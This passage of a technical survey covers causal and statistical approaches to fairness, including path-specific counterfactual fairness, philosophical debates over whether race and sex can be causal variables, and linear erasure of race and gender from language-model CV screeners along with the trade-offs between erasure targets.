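where Ŷ is the prediction. In words, given everything known about this applicant, each possible prediction is as likely for her as a woman as for her as a man. One way to achieve this is to predict only from variables that gender does not influence, including the noise terms.

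Requiring the total effect to be zero on average would be weaker. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which half the population would get a positive prediction in group A and a negative one in group B, and the other half would get the reverse. The average prediction is the same for both groups, yet a change of group would reverse everyone's prediction.

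When only some paths are unacceptable, there are two main ways to proceed. The first, from Nabi and Shpitser's *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2018), constrains how the model is fitted. The statistician writes the unacceptable path-specific effect as a function of the model's parameters, then finds the parameters that fit the data best while keeping this effect close to zero. To predict for a new applicant, the model averages over every variable that the concept influences along an unacceptable path. In the hiring example under the sceptical default, the model would average over wording, so two women with the same experience would get the same score however they had worded their CVs.

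Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that this throws away acceptable information about the individual. Their alternative is to correct the affected variables:

1. Use the fitted equations to infer the individual's noise terms from the observed values.
2. Set the concept to its baseline on the unacceptable arrows only.
3. Recompute the later variables and the prediction, using the individual's own noise terms.

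Suppose Anna has M = 2.4 and P = 3.5, so her score is 6.7. Her experience is 0.4 above the average for women, which gives U_M = 0.4, and the equation for P gives U_P = −0.7. The corrected values depend on which paths have to go:

| Paths removed | M used for the score | M used for P | P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| Sceptical default | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Benevolent default | 2.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
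| All (counterfactual fairness) | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

Anna's score falls by 5, 4 and 7, the amounts computed earlier. The noise term of −0.7 remains in every row, so she still differs from a woman with the same experience who words her CV differently. Computing the benevolent row requires two values of M for the same person, which is the recanting witness problem again.

For nonlinear data, Chiappa and Gillam replace the equations with neural networks and draw many plausible values of the noise terms for each person. They tested this on a census dataset of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 while removing the direct influence of sex and its influence through marital status. Their corrected predictions were 80.2% accurate after 8,000 training steps, compared with 82.9% without the correction. Chiappa and Gillam report that Nabi and Shpitser's approach was 72% accurate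 on the same task.

However, if the fitted equations miss part of gender's influence on experience, that part ends up in the inferred noise and then in the corrected values. Chiappa and Gillam therefore added a training penalty that makes the distributions of inferred noise for men and women more similar. With too much training under this penalty, accuracy fell to 74%, which they describe as the level of a dummy classifier.

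Their method resembles concept erasure in that it takes a list of features and a concept label and returns an edited list. In the hiring example, removing all paths means subtracting 2 from every woman's M and 4 from her P. Women and men then have the same average features, which is the condition for linear guardedness. The penalty on the noise terms similarly stops anyone from inferring gender from values that are supposed to be free of it.

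Under the sceptical default, the correction subtracts only 3 from a woman's P and leaves her M unchanged. Women's averages are still higher by 2 on experience and by 1 on wording, so a probe could still predict gender from the edited features. This is intended, because the remaining difference comes from experience. An ordinary eraser would remove that difference. The other difference is that Chiappa and Gillam work with named variables in a known graph, whereas the entries of a neural network's representation have no names or arrows.

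### Policies that all parties would reject

Causal constraints may lead to bad decisions even with a correct graph and perfect estimates. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical college that can admit a fixed share of its applicants and sees only their race and test score. Race influences educational opportunities, which influence both applicants' preparation and their test scores. Everyone involved wants more graduates and nobody prefers a less diverse student body, but they disagree about how much diversity matters.

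In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, a college decided that race should not influence admission along the path from opportunities to test score to decision. The best policy that obeyed this constraint was a lottery that gave everybody the same chance of admission. Counterfactual fairness led to the same lottery. Another policy would have produced both more graduates and more diversity, so every party would have preferred it.

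The argument for the lottery starts with the applicants who have the highest chance of admission, p, under some fair policy. Fairness requires p to equal the average chance they would have had in the other group, taken over all the test scores they might have got there. No chance is above p, so the average can equal p only if all those chances are p. If any score was possible, everyone in the other group has chance p. The same argument in reverse shows that everyone in the first group does too.

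Adding a variable that race does not influence can produce an odder result. If the college also knew applicants' ages, fair policies could use age but still not test scores.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a more general result under fairly mild conditions. They show that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness has an alternative that all parties would prefer. The result requires that the parties agree on how to rank applicants within a group and on which applicants are worth admitting if places are available. The applicants' values to the college must also vary continuously, including the values they would have had in another group.

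The lottery result requires further conditions. Fairness must hold for applicants with the same full set of observed features, and within the groups of people the policy may distinguish, a change of race must be able to turn any set of features into any other. The lottery result doesn't follow if a change of race would shift everyone's test score by the same amount, because the college could then use a different cut-off for each group. The hiring example has this form, since being a woman adds 2 to everybody's M and 4 to everybody's P. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform shifts to be rare in practice, and they are probably right about real test scores.

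One possible reply draws on a distinction between predictions and decisions in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024). Silva, a co-author of the original paper on counterfactual fairness, argues that the criterion constrains predictions about individuals. A college can then consider other aims when it allocates places, such as a minimum intake from a certain background. This avoids the lottery, but if the college uses race or an uncorrected test score to allocate places, its predictions may be counterfactually fair while its decisions are not.

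Silva also questions whether institutions should take the predicted outcome as given. An applicant from a disadvantaged group may be less likely to graduate because the same obstacles that held back her test score will continue at college. An admissions officer might reject her for her own good. Silva would rather institutions share the burden of failure, for example by letting students transfer easily to a programme that suits them better. This partly answers the objection, because the number of students who graduate under each policy depends on how the college supports them.

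The theorem also doesn't cover the preferences of people who think it wrong in itself for race to influence admission along a certain path. They might accept fewer graduates to avoid that influence, but the theorem gives them a reason to find out how many fewer. An engineer who edits a representation has a similar reason to measure what the edit loses, at least if later decisions will depend on the edited representation alone.

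### Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity

Some researchers doubt that causal analysis adds anything when every path is forbidden. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, compare it with demographic parity, the much simpler requirement that predictions have the same distribution in every group. Checking demographic parity requires only the predictions and the group labels, not a causal graph.

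They argue that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, because a prediction that depends only on background variables independent of the group has the same distribution in each group. For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treat its output as an estimate of a person's background variable. A new predictor that repeats this estimate does not use the group, so it is counterfactually fair in the causal model they have constructed.

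They also ran experiments on law school data. One simple algorithm takes each student's rank within a group and assigns the prediction at the same rank in the whole population. It satisfied demographic parity with an error of 0.921. A method from the original paper on counterfactual fairness also satisfied parity, with a higher error of 0.936. A model with no fairness constraint had an error of 0.881.

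Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity in a simple graph where nothing confounds the group's influence and the predictor uses only noise terms. Bhadane and colleagues prove the same implication for the Berkeley example when there are no hidden common causes. But Silva rejects the claim that parity implies counterfactual fairness, because a number can be labeled a background variable without being one.

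His counterexample standardizes a test score within each group and uses the result as the prediction. Predictions then have the same distribution among women and men, which satisfies demographic parity. Suppose Anna scores two standard deviations above the women's average, so her prediction is 2. If she had been a man, her expected prediction would depend on how closely people's scores as women and as men are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be only 1. No data, even from an experiment, can reveal this correlation, because nobody takes the test as both a woman and a man.

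If being a man would shift everyone's score by the same amount, the correlation is 1 and Anna's prediction stays at 2. Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness then coincide for this predictor, as they would for standardized scores in the hiring example. Silva argues that the uniform shift is itself a strong causal assumption.

The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, because Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor with demographic parity can fail counterfactual fairness when someone else has fixed the causal model. Their claim covers cases where they can choose the model. But a model chosen to make a predictor pass is no evidence that the predictor treats anyone fairly. Silva has the better argument if the causal model is meant to describe how gender influences people's lives. Rosenblatt and Witter's result is still useful as a test, because a predictor that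 violates demographic parity cannot be counterfactually fair under the assumptions of their proof.

Demographic parity is no use as a test once some paths are acceptable. *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2018) compares two ways of ranking ten job candidates. The first uses only education and interview results, but fails the test. The second adds two points for candidates of the favoured race, but passes because its ranking mixes the two races evenly.

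## Checking that the counterfactual makes sense

The calculations so far compare Anna's score with the score she would have had as a man, or as a woman with a man's experience. They produce a number whether or not these phrases describe anything real. Some philosophers and legal scholars think that, for race and sex, they often don't. If those scholars are right, "remove only gender" is not yet a usable instruction, because nobody has said which differences between Anna and a man count as gender.

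### Race as a treatment

Much of this dispute concerns CV audit studies. In the best-known one, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names, such as Greg or Jamal. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, according to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025). On the usual interpretation, the study isolated the effect of race, because nothing else differed between the CVs.

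Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, agrees that such studies can reveal discrimination but rejects this interpretation. Experimenters define the effect of a treatment on a person as the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome without it, for the same person at the same moment. She argues that it must therefore be possible to give the treatment without changing the past. We can do this with a pill, but we can't ask how Hillary Clinton's inauguration in January 2017 would have affected the number of people riding the Washington metro without also changing the campaign and the votes. Race is like the inauguration because it affects where people live, which schools they attend and what medical care they get, so we can't switch a man's race at 23 and leave the rest of him unchanged.

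Statisticians have long made a similar objection, usually on the ground that no experimenter can assign race. Kohler-Hausmann thinks this practical obstacle is beside the point. She objects that researchers can think they have isolated race, in an audit study for example, only if they believe it is something like skin colour, which they could vary alone. She holds that race is a system of social meanings produced by slavery, segregation and much else, and that skin colours and names merely signal it.

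Such a signal also changes what the rest of the CV means. Suppose both applicants list a high-school diploma. Many American cities have neglected schools in Black neighbourhoods, so an employer may think less of the Black applicant's diploma. If the researcher gives the Black applicant a diploma from a mostly white school instead, the employer may make other assumptions. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that there is no race-neutral way to make the two applicants identical.

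If a researcher did strip away every social meaning of race, all that remained would be an employer's dislike of a physical feature, such as freckles, which nobody would amend a constitution to address. In her view, an audit study is evidence of discrimination because most people think that applicants with these credentials deserve equal treatment, given what race is. The researcher makes that moral judgement when choosing what to put on the CVs.

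This is a good argument against the idea that audit studies are morally neutral. It is less effective against counterfactuals in general, because changing the name did cause employers to respond differently. Whether to call that an effect of race remains open.

### Modularity

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a related objection to causal graphs in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* Path-specific effects rely on modularity, the assumption that one causal mechanism can change while the others stay the same. In the earlier hiring example, the direct effect of gender describes the world only if employers would still score women the same way if gender no longer influenced experience.

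Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity fails when a supposed effect is really a constitutive feature, meaning part of what it is to have the concept. Water, for example, consists of two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom. The bonded atoms don't cause the water, and removing one hydrogen leaves a hydroxide ion, which isn't water. Causes come before their effects, whereas a thing and its constitutive features exist at the same time.

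Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. Suppose a graph has arrows between "Catholic" and various beliefs and practices, including Sunday Mass. Under modularity, we could send all Catholics to a synagogue on Saturdays instead and assume that "Catholic" still meant the same and still had its other effects. But a religion whose members all did this would not be Catholicism as we know it. They accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass, since their claim is about the category.

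They say the same about sex and the choice of department in the Berkeley graph. They write that "math is a male-y thing", meaning that people see mathematics as a male field and that this is part of what sex is as a social status. To show why this matters, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't the kind of discrimination that worries us about sex. Now suppose that society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. Being treated this way would then be part of what it means to have such earlobes, and rejecting someone for them would be a different kind of wrong. The direct arrow from sex to admission is therefore objectionable because of the patterns that the graph shows as separate effects of sex.

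If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the link from sex to department choice is not causal, so nobody can cut that arrow. The direct and indirect effects of sex would then not be separate quantities, so an engineer could not remove one and keep the other.

However, an eraser only changes how one program handles one applicant's data, without making mathematics any less male-dominated. Mossé and colleagues give the example of Oona, a girl who isn't allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. We can ask whether she would be allowed to watch it either if she were an adult or if society had different norms about childhood. Erasure is more like changing Oona's age than changing the norms, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann allow that individuals can differ from the norm. Part of their objection still applies, because an engineer must decide whether profession is part of gender or separate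 from it, and a causal graph already assumes an answer.

### Perceptions, bundles and signals

Several researchers have tried to save causal claims about race by choosing a cause that is easier to vary. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed perceived race. As Kohler-Hausmann explains their proposal, the subject of the experiment is the decision-maker, and the treatment is what the decision-maker believes about the applicant's race. The applicant's education and experience came before that belief was formed, so the researcher can hold them fixed.

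This makes the counterfactual much clearer, but it excludes any effect race had on the applicant before the encounter. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) adds that perceived race cannot simply replace race in a causal graph. Race may have influenced an applicant's qualifications, but the current employer's perception of it did not.

In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) doubt that people perceive race separately from everything else. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where a woman moves her lips and waves a stick. Onlookers see a witch casting a spell if she has a pointed hat and warts, and a woman talking to herself if she doesn't. They would perceive different actions in the two cases even if a researcher claimed to vary only her status as a witch and hold her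 actions fixed.

A prosecutor who reads two files with no prior arrests may be in a similar position. If the prosecutor believes that Black people face a higher lifetime risk of arrest, a clean record is more surprising in a Black defendant's file. The two defendants have the same number of arrests but differ in how far they depart from the prosecutor's expectations. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also cite psychological research in which people were more likely to interpret a push as violent when the person pushing was Black. They conclude that researchers must decide which similarities call for equal treatment before deciding what to hold fixed.

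The perception view suits language models better than it suits people, because a model screening CVs receives only text and can respond to race or gender only through its own encoding of them. That makes this objection important for erasure. Suppose a model encodes the word "assertive" differently after reading "Anna" than after reading "Adam". Removing a gender direction from the final vector may not remove that difference, because the difference could lie along another direction.

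Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested treating race as a "bundle of sticks", a set of components such as name, dialect and neighbourhood. Researchers can vary one component at a time, which fits how they run experiments. But Weinberger objects that Sen and Wasow say little about why a given component belongs in the bundle, so they cannot explain why an auditor replaces Greg with Jamal rather than any other name. Kohler-Hausmann objects that changing one component may change what the others do. For example, Mossé and colleagues point out that researchers running an audit study could send out so many CVs from applicants named Jamal that recruiters changed their minds about how common the name is among Black people. Researchers can ignore this problem in a small study, but probably not for a policy that affects a whole labour market.

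Weinberger's own proposal is that the auditor manipulates a signal of race. He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The researcher can learn about the effect of authenticity this way because buyers normally rely on such listings. Similarly, an auditor sets the name to what it would probably have been if the applicant had belonged to another race. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose their names using birth certificates and a survey. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American names, because respondents did not perceive them that way.

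Sometimes researchers can block a signal instead of changing it. Weinberger describes a study that compared the racial make-up of drivers stopped by day and by night, assuming that police cannot see a driver's race in the dark. A larger disparity by day would suggest that officers were using race. This study is the closest parallel to erasure, which also hides a signal without replacing it.

The signal view works best when there are only a few signals. Weinberger illustrates the difficulty with a staged version of a 2016 presidential debate in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the real one, partly because he smiled so much. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less, as men usually do, but then his other gestures might need to change too. Weinberger accepts that once the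 list of signals becomes open-ended, the counterfactual question has no clear causal meaning. He also acknowledges that his approach cannot separate race from class and may imply that an employer who rejects a white applicant after mistaking him for Black has not racially discriminated against him.

Mossé and colleagues think the signal view has a larger drawback. To preserve modularity, Weinberger must treat education, social position and everything else that might be part of race as a mere signal of it. Race itself would then consist of little more than appearance and ancestry. That is a respectable position, but taking it means rejecting the view of race that led to the problem.

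### Race as an abstraction

Mossé and colleagues instead put race and its constituents in separate causal models, then state how the models correspond. They introduce the idea with a bird that someone has trained to peck at anything red. The analysis has four steps:

1. Write a detailed model in which the shade of an object (crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise) determines whether the bird pecks.
2. Write a simpler model in which only the colour matters, and the colour is either red or blue.
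3. State an alignment, a rule that translates the detailed model into the simpler one. Crimson and scarlet become red, while cyan and turquoise become blue.
4. Check that the alignment is causally consistent. Changing an object from crimson to cyan in the detailed model and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change first and then changing red to blue in the simpler model.

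The alignment passes because changing any shade of red to any shade of blue stops the bird from pecking. The simpler model is therefore an abstraction of the detailed one. If the bird pecked at crimson but ignored scarlet, the alignment would fail, because the effect of changing "red" to "blue" would depend on the shade of red. The change would stop the pecking if the shade was crimson but make no difference if it was scarlet.

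Colour and shade cannot both be variables in one modular model, because nobody can turn a red object blue while keeping it crimson. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raised this problem about sex and its constitutive features. If colour and shade are in separate models, modularity only has to hold within each model. The link between colour and shade is then part of the alignment between the models, where we would expect a change in one to involve a change in the other.

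Suppose a CV has the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university. The detailed model contains the applicant's name, education, work history, appearance, ancestry and so on. The simpler model contains race and whether the applicant gets an interview. The alignment specifies which combinations of details count as which race. Some people would base it only on appearance and ancestry, while others would add social facts, possibly including names and schools.

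An audit study uses a second alignment, which ignores everything that is not on the CV. Many different people could have the same CV. If it bears the name Greg, most of them are probably white, and if it bears the name Jamal, most of them are probably Black. Changing the name therefore corresponds to changing the most likely race. If both alignments are causally consistent, then

P(callback | do(race 1)) − P(callback | do(race 2)) = P(callback | do(CV 1)) − P(callback | do(CV 2)),

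where "do" means that an intervention sets the value. In words, the effect of changing the name on the CV equals the effect of changing race.

This equation might be false, because replacing Harvard with Howard would also usually change the most likely race but could have a different effect on callbacks. Suppose, for illustration, that changing Greg to Jamal lowers an applicant's chance of a callback by 3 percentage points and changing Harvard to Howard lowers it by 8. Race would then have no single effect, just as colour has no single effect on a bird that ignores scarlet. Mossé and colleagues allow approximate consistency, in which almost all the individual effects are close to their average. Here the average is 5.5 if both changes get equal weight, but someone has to choose the weights. Whether 3 and 8 are close enough to the average is also partly a judgement about how the average will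 be used.

### Contesting the alignment

Stating an alignment doesn't make it correct. In *Bostock*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2020, an employer had fired a man for being gay. As Mossé and colleagues describe it, the majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and concluded that firing him was sex discrimination. The dissenting justices compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides changed the employee's sex, but they disagreed about what else should change with it.

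Deciding what belongs to a concept doesn't always settle what to vary. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a man and a woman who apply for jobs with identical CVs and identical skirts. The applicants differ in more than sex, because a skirt means something different on a man. Mossé and colleagues agree that dress may be part of gender, but an auditor could still give both applicants skirts to find out how employers treat men who dress unconventionally. In their account, an experimenter who varies a feature is committed to treating it as part of the concept, but may hold part of the concept fixed if that gives the comparison that matters.

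The people being compared may also be unusual, since few real applicants named Jamal may have the rest of Greg's CV. Mossé and colleagues do not think this necessarily invalidates the comparison, but choosing this comparison requires a moral argument. Someone might believe, for instance, that Black students from mostly white schools deserve the same opportunities as their white classmates, however few of them there are.

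The abstraction view therefore leaves much of the dispute unresolved. Mossé and colleagues say it is an open question whether any plausible alignment for race is even approximately consistent across settings. They also set aside the possibility that race, class and gender are parts of one another, with no lower level from which to build them. The question of consistency also applies to every audit study, since each relies on some alignment whether or not the researchers write it down.

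### How contrast data define the concept

An engineer who fits an eraser also relies on an alignment. The engineer fits it to contrast data, which are examples with different labels for the concept, and any systematic difference between the labelled groups counts as part of the concept.

Take the earlier two-coordinate drawing of nurses and engineers, and split the gender coordinate into name and pronoun, each +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. Profession still averages 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men. Suppose the eraser removes the direction that joins the two groups' averages. The result depends on the contrast data:

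| Contrast data | Difference in averages (name, pronoun, profession) | What still predicts gender in ordinary CVs |
|---|---|---|
| The same CVs with names swapped | (2, 0, 0) | Pronouns, always; profession, four times in five |
| The same CVs with names and pronouns swapped | (2, 2, 0) | Profession, four times in five |
| Women's and men's whole biographies | (2, 2, 1.2) | Nothing that a linear probe can use |

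An eraser fitted on whole biographies removes much of the difference in profession along with gender, reducing the distance between a female nurse and a male engineer on the profession coordinate from 2 to about 0.7. An eraser fitted on swapped names and pronouns does not change that distance. All three erasers equalise the averages of the two groups in their own contrast data, so each would pass a test for linear guardedness on that data. Only the eraser fitted on whole biographies would pass the test on ordinary CVs.

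In a real language model, features don't have separate axes, and swapping a name changes other features too. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite studies in which Black-sounding names led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records. A language model may have learned similar associations from text. If so, the difference between the vectors for "Greg" and "Jamal" includes some of what the model infers about class, even if the engineer keeps every other word on the CV the same.

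### Removing race and gender from CV screeners

Karvonen and Marks's hiring-bias study is a practical example. They gave language models 111 real CVs from information technology, with names that signalled race and gender, and asked whether each applicant should get an interview. Some prompts also included the name, location and culture of a real company such as Meta or General Motors, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias, and Karvonen and Marks averaged the results over the four. The gaps that appeared with these realistic details consistently favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

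To remove race and gender, they used contrast data from a different source, a collection of short, artificial descriptions of decisions about hiring, credit and similar matters. These gave a person's race and gender either explicitly or through names and pronouns. The edit worked as follows:

1. At each layer of the model, average the vectors for each group, such as white and Black people, over all positions in the text.
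2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
3. Find the value b halfway between the two groups' averages along u.
4. When the model reads a new CV, replace each vector v with v − (v·u − b)u, so that its position along u is always b.

After the edit, the gaps were usually below 1%. The edit applies at every layer, so later layers have less information about gender to use when interpreting other words. This may also limit the problem with "assertive" described above. Setting the position along u to zero instead of to b damaged some models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

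Karvonen and Marks also tested a clue that was not a name or pronoun. They anonymised the CVs and added a line saying that the applicant was an active member of a university's alumni technology network. The university was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white with broadly similar academic standing (Georgetown or Emory). This line alone was enough to make models show bias. Removing the race direction fitted on the artificial descriptions significantly reduced that bias.

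In Mossé and colleagues' terms, this is some evidence that names and universities affect these models through a shared encoding of race. Karvonen and Marks admit that a university may also suggest prestige, region or academic focus, and they consider the edit's success their best evidence that race was involved. That evidence isn't conclusive, because names and universities may both carry information about class, which the edit would also reduce.

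After the edit, the model probably still represents that the applicant went to Howard, because the edit only sets one number to a fixed value at each position and layer, and other directions can still encode the university. In effect, the edit separates what the line on the CV implies about race from the rest of its information. Two measurements suggest that little else changed. In settings without bias, the edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral and by 1–3.7% for Gemma-3. Neither measurement directly tests whether the models could still use the information about education in the CVs.

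An eraser may not work as well in a new setting. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) located race in Gemma's representations during university admissions decisions, then used the result to edit hiring decisions. A measure of bias fell from 7.28 to 2.67. In LLaMA 3.2, however, similar transfers between settings achieved little, and the researchers concluded that representations of race are specific to the decision task. Karvonen and Marks had more success across settings, so the evidence is mixed. It would be sensible to repeat the check for causal consistency whenever an eraser is used on a new task.

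### Constituent, effect, cause or bystander

Before collecting contrast data, an engineer can classify each feature that correlates with the concept by asking up to three questions:

1. Can we describe a change in the concept that leaves this feature alone and is still the change we care about? If not, the feature is a constituent.
2. If we can, would changing the concept change the feature? If so, it is an effect.
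3. If not, would changing the feature change the concept? If so, it is a cause. Otherwise it is a bystander, which correlates with the concept because of a common cause or the way someone collected the data.

| Answer | Example | In the contrast data | What to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constituent | "She" in a CV, when the concept is gender | Vary it with the concept | Remove it with the concept |
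| Effect | Nursing experience, when the concept is gender | Hold it fixed if it is a resolving variable; vary it if it is a proxy | Follow the label |
| Cause | Parents' religion, when the concept is the applicant's religion | Hold it fixed | Keep it, unless it would be unacceptable to infer the concept from it |
| Bystander | The CV's file format, if the women's CVs happen to be newer | Balance it across the groups | Keep it, unless the aim is to hide the concept |

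If the purpose is privacy, as with the hospital's chest tubes, these distinctions matter much less.

People will disagree about some features. For example, a Howard degree could be part of race under one alignment and a qualification that race influences under another. The engineer can fit one eraser with the degree varied and another with it held fixed, then compare the resulting decisions. If the decisions are nearly the same, the disagreement matters little for that screener. Otherwise, the people responsible for the screener have to choose an alignment and defend it to the applicants whose results depend on it.

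## Turning the decision into a statistical target for the eraser

Once people have classified the routes leading out of the concept and decided which features belong to it, an engineer has to express their decision as a condition on data. E without brackets is the original representation, and E′ is the erased one. Z is the concept, as before, and W is the permitted label, whose information E′ is meant to keep. In the CV screener, W is profession (1 for a nurse, 0 for an engineer), and in the hospital it is whether the patient has a collapsed lung.

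Three conditions are worth comparing:

- **Global target:** E′ is independent of Z. Women's vectors have the same distribution as men's.
- **Conditional target:** E′ is independent of Z among inputs with the same W. Female nurses' vectors have the same distribution as male nurses', and likewise for engineers.
- **Path target:** E′ changes with Z only along legitimate paths.

The global and conditional targets have weaker, linear versions that compare only averages. The linear version of the global target is linear guardedness, Cov(E′, Z) = 0. For the conditional target, the covariance must be zero within each value of W. The path target is a counterfactual condition that the path-specific effect of Z on E′ along the unacceptable paths must be zero. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) places the same constraint on a predictor.

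The global target keeps only what is statistically unrelated to gender, so the more closely profession and gender are related, the less information about profession remains. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes an experiment in which the information worth keeping depended more and more strongly on the concept. As that dependence grew, the concept stayed unreadable, but the information worth keeping gradually declined.

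The conditional target keeps all information about profession, including what can be inferred about gender from profession. It requires removing all other information about gender, even if harmless, such as a hobby that female nurses list more often than male nurses do.

The path target can keep several legitimate influences at once. It also keeps information that predicts Z without being an effect of Z, such as parents' religion, so it is unsuitable for hiding a concept. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution*, call this kind of requirement "selective invariance". They accept that a purely statistical condition can be enough when there is one requirement and one fixed dataset, but argue that causal knowledge is needed once accuracy matters too. Accuracy nearly always matters in erasure, since otherwise deleting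 the whole vector would be enough.

### What the permitted label reveals

Anyone who knows that an applicant is a nurse can guess that the applicant is a woman and be right four times in five, without seeing the applicant's vector. He et al. call this imputation and distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is whatever E′ reveals about Z beyond what W reveals.

They measure both with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher score than a randomly chosen man, counting ties as half. Let β be the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are. Someone who scores people by profession alone achieves

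1/2 + |β|/2,

which is 0.8 when the shares are 80% and 20%. If E′ meets the conditional target, no score computed from it can do better, because the vector then adds nothing to profession. An AUROC of 0.9 would therefore prove conditional leakage. An AUROC of 0.7 would not rule it out, since an attacker might rank people badly across professions and still tell female nurses from male ones.

Whether imputation matters depends on the purpose. A hospital that shares vectors for detecting collapsed lungs has presumably accepted that recipients can use a collapsed lung to guess whether a patient has a chest tube. He et al. compare this to differential privacy, which also allows inferences about a person that follow from population statistics.

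### Why the global and conditional targets conflict

He and colleagues proved that no eraser can meet both targets, even in their linear versions, if W and Z are associated and a linear signal for W survives.

Suppose again that 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, and that some linear score computed from E′ is one unit higher for nurses than for engineers, among women and men alike. If male engineers average 0, male nurses average 1 and men as a whole average 0.2. If female engineers average m, female nurses average m + 1 and women as a whole average m + 0.8. The global target requires the two overall averages to be equal:

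m + 0.8 = 0.2, so m = −0.6.

Women must score 0.6 lower than men in the same profession. The eraser has removed the difference between the groups by creating one between equally qualified people. In general, if the score separates the two values of W by d units in both groups, the difference between women and men with the same W is −βd. In the earlier drawing with a profession axis and a gender axis, the number left after erasure separated the professions by 2, and women were 1.2 below men in the same profession.

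The score could instead separate nurses from engineers by different amounts among women and men. If female and male engineers both averaged 0, male nurses' average score would have to be four times as high as female nurses', which also violates the conditional target.

To prove this in general, suppose the conditional target holds, so the score averages g₁ for nurses and g₀ for engineers, regardless of gender. The women's average then exceeds the men's by β(g₁ − g₀). The global target requires this difference to be zero, so either β is zero or the score's average is the same for nurses and engineers.

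The same argument works for the whole vector. Let q be the share of inputs with W = 1, let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average vectors for the two values of W, and let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the shares of each with Z = 1. Write c₁ and c₀ for the covariance between E and Z within each value of W. Then

Cov(E, Z) = [(1 − q)c₀ + qc₁] + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The bracket is the within-label part, which comes from differences between women and men in the same profession. The other term is the part that runs through W. It is large when professions have very different vectors and very different shares of women. For the two-axis drawing, with Z coded as 1 for women and 0 for men, the numbers are:

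| | Profession axis | Gender axis |
|---|---|---|
| Within-label part | 0 | 0.32 |
| Part that runs through W | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Cov(E, Z) | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A linear eraser with the global target removes the direction in the bottom row, which mixes the two axes. With the conditional target, it only has to remove the direction in the top row, so it can leave the profession axis unchanged.

After global erasure, the two parts must add to zero. The part that runs through W is not zero as long as W and Z are associated and nurses and engineers still have different average vectors, so the within-label part cannot be zero either. The conflict therefore remains even with an eraser designed to preserve the covariance with W, as Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters propose.

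He and colleagues also derive whose rankings become less accurate, assuming that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in each combination of gender and profession. Suppose nurses score two standard deviations above engineers of the same gender, so that a random nurse outranks a random engineer 92% of the time. If global erasure preserves these rankings within each gender, a female nurse will outrank a male engineer only 71% of the time, while a male nurse will outrank a female engineer 99% of the time. Pairs of a female nurse and a male engineer make up 64% of all nurse-engineer pairs, and pairs of a male nurse and a female engineer only 4%, so the overall figure falls from 92% to 79%.

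The same result holds for full independence when whole distributions replace averages. Fairness researchers know it as the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds, which requires predictions to be independent of group among people with the same true outcome.

### Independence that still reveals the concept

The global target can fail to protect Z even when W and Z are unrelated. Let W and Z each be decided by a fair coin, and let E′ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This is the exclusive-or function:

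| W | Z | E′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

E′ is 1 for half the inputs with Z = 1 and half of those with Z = 0, so E′ alone provides no information about Z. But E′ and W together determine Z exactly. He et al. use this example to show that even perfect global erasure can leave complete conditional leakage.

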